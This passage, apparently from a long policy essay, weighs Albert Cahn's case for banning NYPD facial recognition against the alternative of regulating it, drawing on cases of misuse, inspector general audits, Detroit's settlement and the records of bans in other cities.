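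The New Year's Eve report is the most damaging, because Amnesty quotes it at some length. The person who made it complained that the men "had no females with them" and that one had yelled on his phone. The quoted passage doesn't describe a crime. It's hard to see why police needed to identify the men by their faces, even if guarding a huge crowd means following up weak tips.

The other examples are harder to judge. Amnesty calls "cops should die" hyperbole, while a detective might treat it as a possible threat. The rest of the post could matter a lot. The music video might have shown evidence of a crime. Amnesty also lists a graffiti artist whom police "seemingly" identified and arrested over an anti-police slogan. Graffiti is illegal, so the complaint is about selective enforcement, and supporting it would require knowing how police treated other graffiti.

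These findings still strengthen Cahn's argument about accurate surveillance. If Amnesty's account is right, the NYPD had already identified at least one protester this way a month before he and Selinger warned about it in July 2020. But we can't tell from a handful of cases how common such searches were, and the groups presumably picked the worst ones.

### Lookalikes and edited faces

S.T.O.P. often cites the best-known misuse of facial recognition in New York, which Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology brought to light. In April 2017, a store camera recorded a man apparently stealing beer from a CVS. The picture was pixelated and partly blocked, and the NYPD's search returned nothing useful. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so police searched with a picture of Harrelson instead. They picked a candidate from the results and made an arrest.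 The center described the case in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

The suspect and the candidate may both look like Harrelson without looking like each other, because one may share his jaw and the other his eyes. Detectives did compare the candidate with the original picture, but that picture had been too poor for the software to use.

Georgetown also found that NYPD staff edited probe images, the photos they submit for a search. For example, they pasted open eyes or closed lips from other people's pictures onto a suspect's face. The software then searches for a match using features that partly belong to a stranger. Unlike brightening or cropping a picture, which changes how clearly the face shows, pasting in a mouth invents evidence about what the suspect looks like.

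Georgetown counted 2,878 arrests that followed facial recognition searches in the NYPD's first five and a half years with the technology. That figure measures how much police relied on it. It is unknown how many of the arrests were mistaken or began with an edited picture. Eleni Manis, S.T.O.P.'s research director, has called doctoring photos before a search "common," but Georgetown's examples don't show how often police did this.

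The NYPD also tried to get some of its records back from Georgetown, saying it had released them by mistake. Clare Garvie, a researcher at the Georgetown center, called the department's disclosures inconsistent and selective, according to Biometric Update.

In March 2020 the NYPD added rules on facial recognition to its patrol guide. Detectives had to send requests to the Facial Identification Section, which would search arrest and parole photos, and they were told to treat a match as "an investigative lead only". That year the department also banned searches using photos of celebrity lookalikes. The written rules were an improvement, but the searches for the singers and the Black Lives Matter protester came after them, and the match in the Trevis Williams case came from a unit other than the Facial Identification Section.

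### Clearview's gallery

Clearview AI built its gallery by copying photos from social media and other websites without asking the people in them, so it can identify people police have never arrested. In early 2020, the company said the gallery held about 3 billion images.

Such a gallery is less skewed toward the people police arrest most, which removes one source of racial disparity. But its size makes false matches a bigger problem. In the simple model used earlier, software that makes one false match per 10 million comparisons returns an average of 0.2 wrong candidates from a gallery of 2 million photos and 300 from a gallery of 3 billion. Clearview would need far more accurate software, or a much stricter threshold, to return as few wrong candidates as a search of the smaller gallery.

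The NYPD tried Clearview before it had written rules. News 12's *Legal Aid Society calls NYPD use of facial recognition technology 'unreliable'* (2021) reports that the Legal Aid Society obtained emails between the department and the company from late 2018 to early 2020 through a records request, and disclosed them in April 2021. The usual figure for the trial, more than 11,000 searches, comes from company data leaked to BuzzFeed News in 2020. If that figure is right, the trial involved about half as many searches as the 22,069 the NYPD disclosed for its whole facial recognition program over three years. It isn't clear whether that total includes any of the Clearview searches.

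HuffPost reported in 2020 that Clearview had hired several people from the far right, and critics have faulted the company for it. The hires are a fair reason to worry about who holds New Yorkers' photos, but they aren't evidence of how the NYPD used the tool.

In 2025 the news site THE CITY revealed that the Fire Department had used Clearview to help police identify a pro-Palestinian protester. The NYPD referred questions to the Fire Department, which said approved fire marshals have access to Clearview, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Valentina Morales, the judge in the protester's case, wrote that where the state collects so much information, "transparency must remain a touchstone, lest fairness be lost".

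Cahn accused the NYPD of hiding its surveillance and breaking city law, and called the Fire Department complicit. Whether the NYPD broke the law depends on what its published policies had to cover. Cahn's practical point is stronger, because a detective could avoid the NYPD's restrictions on searches outside its own gallery by getting Clearview results from another city agency. S79, the state bill that Cahn supported, would have prevented this. The case also makes his warning about protests more plausible.

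S.T.O.P. is trying to find out how much the NYPD still deals with Clearview. In 2023 and 2024 the group filed 13 more records requests, on subjects including the department's relationship with Clearview, its surveillance of protesters and its citywide camera network. *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records Might Land Commissioner Tisch* (Pinto, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the NYPD still hadn't complied and was facing possible contempt of court in a fight over some 125,000 records.

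## Why a ban instead of regulation?

In the op-ed he wrote with Magee, Cahn barely explained why rules wouldn't be enough. He offered more of an argument a few weeks later in the NY Daily News, where he and Hoylman compared facial recognition with stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping people on the street and patting them down for weapons. They wrote that many New Yorkers had believed for years that the tactic "could be targeted and refined", but by the time the city admitted its mistake, police had traumatized hundreds of thousands of people.

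The history is less favorable to a ban than this suggests, because New York never banned stop-and-frisk. Police may still stop someone they reasonably suspect of a crime. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that the NYPD was making stops unconstitutionally and appointed a monitor. Recorded stops fell from about 685,000 in 2011 to fewer than 14,000 in 2019. Lawsuits, court supervision and political pressure brought about most of that decline.

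But the monitor is still finding violations. *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* (Lane, 2026) reports that these units missed nearly every benchmark the monitor had set for 2025, and that 91% of the people they stopped were Black or Hispanic. The NYPD also underreported almost 10,000 stops in a year, according to *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026), so the official totals make the department look somewhat better than it is.

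If facial recognition followed the same course as stop-and-frisk, regulation would greatly reduce the number of searches but leave some illegal ones. However, the kind of lawsuits that reined in stop-and-frisk would be much harder to bring over face searches, which helps Cahn's case. People whom police stop on the street know about it and can complain or sue, but people whose photos come up in a face search usually never find out.

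### How far would a warrant rule go?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts have traditionally held that people have little privacy in public places. Manis and colleagues describe how the Supreme Court began to qualify that rule. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a car for 28 days with a GPS device. The Court ruled against them on the narrow ground that attaching the device was a trespass, though some justices were more concerned about how much the tracking revealed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had committed no trespass but had obtained more than a week of phone company records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had been near. The Court held that people have a legitimate expectation of privacy in such a record of their movements, so police generally need a warrant to get it.

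Police could track someone by searching for their face in footage from many cameras. In 2019 Jessica Tisch, then the NYPD's technology chief and now its commissioner, said the department had access to 20,000 cameras. Manis and colleagues see no clear reason why tracking someone this way should be less suspect than tracking their phone.

In an ordinary police search, by contrast, the detective has one picture and already knows where and when it was taken. The software adds a name, not a record of the person's movements. The Supreme Court also said in *Carpenter* that it was not calling security cameras into question. So even if courts extended the ruling to facial recognition, it would probably cover prolonged tracking but not the single identifications that make up most police use, including identifying a protester from one photo. It also wouldn't clearly cover agencies that use the technology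 for purposes other than law enforcement.

This is a good reason not to leave the problem to the courts, but not a reason to reject warrants, because a legislature can demand more than the Constitution does. Manis and colleagues themselves report that Massachusetts had already barred government use of facial recognition without a court order. New York could require a judge's approval for every search.

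A law requiring warrants might well have stopped the NYPD from searching for the two men who weren't dancing on New Year's Eve, since the report about them described no crime. It probably wouldn't have helped Trevis Williams, because a judge would have had little reason to refuse a search for a man filmed committing public lewdness, and the software would have returned the same lookalike. Warrants therefore address Cahn's worry about surveillance much better than his worry about false matches.

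### Does the NYPD follow its own rules?

Cahn's claim that the NYPD can't be trusted to follow rules is easier to test, because the city has audited the department's surveillance since the POST Act passed in 2020. The law requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. It also requires the inspector general for the NYPD, who works within the city's Department of Investigation (DOI), to check each year whether police comply.

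The inspector general's first check, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), found that the NYPD had "largely complied" with the duty to publish its policies. But most of the policies were so generic that the office couldn't meaningfully assess whether police were following them. The office made 15 recommendations. The two about facial recognition were that the NYPD write down which changes its staff may make to a probe image and periodically audit the unit that runs the searches.

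Both requests were modest, especially after Georgetown's findings about edited faces. But the NYPD rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations, including both on facial recognition, according to the Daily Dot.

The department isn't always this resistant to oversight. The NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) reports that the NYPD has fully implemented 58% of the office's recommendations since 2015 and rejected 17%. The department has since carried out at least one of the 2022 recommendations. The City Council amended the POST Act in 2025, and the NYPD revised its facial recognition policy in February 2026 to comply.

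At a February 2025 council hearing, Deputy Commissioner Gerber acknowledged that police had not always followed department policies perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). Council Member Tiffany Cabán pointed out that the NYPD hadn't updated the statistics on its facial recognition page since 2019.

The inspector general's latest report, of November 17, 2026, found that the NYPD largely complies with the POST Act but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, as The Chief reports. "Largely complies" sounds reassuring, but the Act is mostly about publishing policies. The findings on how police ran their searches are worse:

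- About 8,700 searches by the Intelligence Division went without the supervisor's review that NYPD policy requires, according to CaraComp.
- Investigators used public photos of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). The 2020 ban on celebrity lookalikes was supposed to prevent this.
- One unit made nearly 100 approved requests to US Customs and Border Protection to search photos outside the NYPD's own gallery. These followed the rules, but they show how far a search can reach with permission.

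CaraComp's two posts both give about 26,000 searches in 2025, but one attributes them to the Facial Identification Section and the other to the Intelligence Division. The first post also says that 8,700 was a third of the Intelligence Division's searches, which would mean the division alone ran about 26,000 and the NYPD's total was higher. Either way, the unreviewed searches came from the division that produced the match in the Trevis Williams case. The Legal Aid Society (2025) had already complained in August 2025 that a unit in that division wasn't properly documenting its use of facial recognition.

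DOI's commissioner, Nadia Shihata, concluded that there is "room for the NYPD to strengthen transparency and control". The report makes 17 recommendations, which the NYPD says it is reviewing. Someone who favors regulation could argue that oversight is working, though slowly, because the inspector general couldn't audit the department's compliance in 2022 but four years later could count the searches that skipped a step. A supporter of a ban can point out that the department was still skipping a basic check six years after the POST Act passed, and that the inspector general can only recommend changes.

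Cahn has used the NYPD's technology oversight law to argue both for and against regulation. In 2024 he called it essential to gaining a modicum of insight into what the department buys, according to *New York Police Department flouts technology oversight law, report finds* (2024). He seems to be right that the NYPD often doesn't follow its rules, but so far breaking them has mostly had no consequences. Nobody has tried a rule under which, for example, a court throws out any match that a supervisor didn't review. The record is strong evidence against trusting the department to police itself, but weaker evidence that enforceable rules would fail.

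### The case for keeping it

Police defend facial recognition by pointing to the crimes it helps solve. In a June 2019 New York Times op-ed, *How Facial Recognition Makes You Safer*, James O'Neill, then the NYPD commissioner, wrote that detectives made 7,024 requests in 2018, which produced 1,851 possible matches and led to 998 arrests. He also argued that the technology can clear innocent people. When the NYPD published its 2020 rules, it called facial recognition "an important tool in solving crime", according to Biometric Update's *NYPD’s new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban*.

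This is a serious argument. Even if detectives would have solved most of those cases anyway, the rest could include rapes and murders, and the victims of unsolved crimes are also disproportionately Black and Latino. But we can't tell from the 998 arrests how many cases depended on the search, or how many of the people arrested were guilty. Cahn mostly replies that the errors and the potential for surveillance outweigh the benefits. A ban would leave some additional crimes unsolved, and he hasn't said how many he would accept.

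*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, compared 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020, using differences in when police departments adopted the technology. It found that adoption was followed by lower rates of violent felonies and homicide, without larger racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. This is not strong evidence that facial recognition reduces crime, because departments that buy it may also buy cameras, hire analysts or change tactics around the same time, and the effects are hard to separate. An earlier study by some of the same researchers associated the technology with larger racial disparities in arrests overall. Cahn doesn't appear to have responded to either study.

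A more moderate critic could accept much of what Cahn says about misuse and still ask for narrower rules, such as allowing searches only for serious crimes. Limiting searches to murders, rapes, felony assaults and robberies would have eliminated about two-thirds of the NYPD's possible matches in 2019. It would also have ruled out the searches over graffiti and a music video. But it wouldn't make the remaining matches more accurate, and a false match is more dangerous in a murder case than in a shoplifting case. Cahn's general answer, that the NYPD can't be trusted with the tool, also applies, although this rule would be easier to audit than most because each request has to include a case or complaint number.

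Another option is to require corroboration before an arrest, but police can satisfy that rule with almost anything. Manis and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which police ran facial recognition on security footage of a man stealing socks from a T.J. Maxx in New York. They texted a single photo of the candidate to the store's security guard and asked, "is this the person?" Police then arrested the man in the photo, who had been in a delivery room while his wife was in labor, according to his lawyer. On paper, an eyewitness had confirmed the match. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, October 2026) describes police in Florida treating candidates as probable cause.

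Detroit has a stricter rule. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, police there may not arrest someone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a lineup that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence first, which closes the loophole in the T.J. Maxx case. The city also had to train officers and review past cases in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

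Detroit police ran nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to figures cited in Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Relative to population, the NYPD's 26,000 searches are about 200 times as many. Detroit's example is probably the best evidence against Cahn's claim that the technology "cannot be reformed". However, Detroit police changed their practices after three people they had misidentified sued the city, and the settlement is enforceable in court. New York has no equivalent. The U.S. House bill *H.R. 4695* (2025) would regulate police use nationally by requiring search logs, audits, tests for accuracy and bias, and notice. The notice requirement would make it easier to bring lawsuits like those in Detroit.

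The security technologist Bruce Schneier objects to bans for a different reason. In *We're Banning Facial Recognition. We're Missing the Point*, a January 2020 New York Times op-ed, he argued that banning facial recognition leaves in place other ways to identify people, such as by their phones, license plates or gait. In his view, the problem is that governments and companies identify people without their consent, link that to other data about them, and treat them differently as a result.

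New York partly bears out Schneier's objection. DOI noted in 2022 that a car going from Queens to Manhattan passes dozens of automated license plate readers. S79 partly met the objection by also covering gait and voice, but it left out phones and license plates. Cahn doesn't seem to have answered Schneier directly. He could reply that people can take the subway instead of driving and leave their phones at home, but they can't leave their faces behind. That makes facial recognition a sensible place to start, though it doesn't show that a ban would stop police from tracking protesters.

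### What happened where bans passed

One objection to Cahn's argument from distrust is that a department that ignores other rules might ignore a ban too. The best reply is that a ban is easier to enforce than regulation. If every search is a violation, an auditor doesn't have to judge whether a supervisor's review was adequate. A department with no contract, software or specialist unit also can't run many searches.

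Results elsewhere partly support this. San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2019, and Cahn and Hoylman counted Minneapolis as the fourteenth city in early 2021. But police in some of these cities got other agencies to search for them. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had obtained at least 13 from a neighboring department. These known searches are few compared with the NYPD's tens of thousands, but the true number could be higher, since officers have good reason not to record a forbidden request.

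New York already has this problem without a ban. A fire marshal used Clearview to identify a pro-Palestinian protester for the NYPD, and the search turned up photos from the young man's high school formal, a school play and his graduation, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. The federal government may soon make such workarounds easier. A Department of Homeland Security document outlines plans to give local police the technology immigration agents use, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. A state ban couldn't stop federal agents from searching, but it could forbid local officers to use the app or request a search, as S79 would have done.

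Bans can also be politically fragile. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, after murders had risen, it allowed police to use it again for violent crimes. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, which the legislature gave, with conditions, the next year. Vermont soon exempted investigations of child sexual exploitation from its ban. These places moved toward the regulated use that Cahn rejects, which suggests that a ban is hard to sustain once voters are worried about crime. San Francisco's ban has lasted longer. There is little good evidence about how any of these bans affected crime or wrongful arrests, so neither side can base much of its case on those effects.

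### Shops and housing first

S79 and Assembly Bill A768, from the same session, both failed to pass. A768 was much narrower and would have stopped police from treating a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause. New York City lawmakers took up private uses of the technology instead.

By 2023 the City Council was considering bills to restrict biometric technology in homes and businesses. Cahn welcomed them in *New York City Finally Faces Down Facial Recognition*, published in Gotham Gazette. He described how Radio City Music Hall had used facial recognition to eject a mother from a Rockettes show because she worked for a law firm that had sued the venue's owners. He also warned that landlords could use entry logs to claim that rent-stabilized tenants weren't really living in their apartments. But he wrote that the bills had a "vital piece missing: The NYPD", and he blamed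 "City Council bureaucracy" for stalling a ban on police use. He exaggerated in claiming that the department had made "no effort" to address the technology's dangers, given the 2020 rules, but the exaggeration is understandable because the department refused DOI's two recommendations.

Police and private uses call for somewhat different arguments. A store that misidentifies a customer can throw that person out but can't jail them for months. But a store also has a weaker case for using the technology than a detective investigating a murder, so private uses are politically easier to ban. A law against them would not meet Cahn's main demand, which is a ban on police use.

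The same division persisted in 2026. That August, Guerrero (2026) reported in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* on new bills aimed at face and voice scans in the city's businesses and residences. Mayor Zohran Mamdani could restrict the NYPD without a new law, since the police commissioner answers to him. But he kept Tisch on as commissioner, and the policy the department issued a month into his term still allows searches without a warrant.
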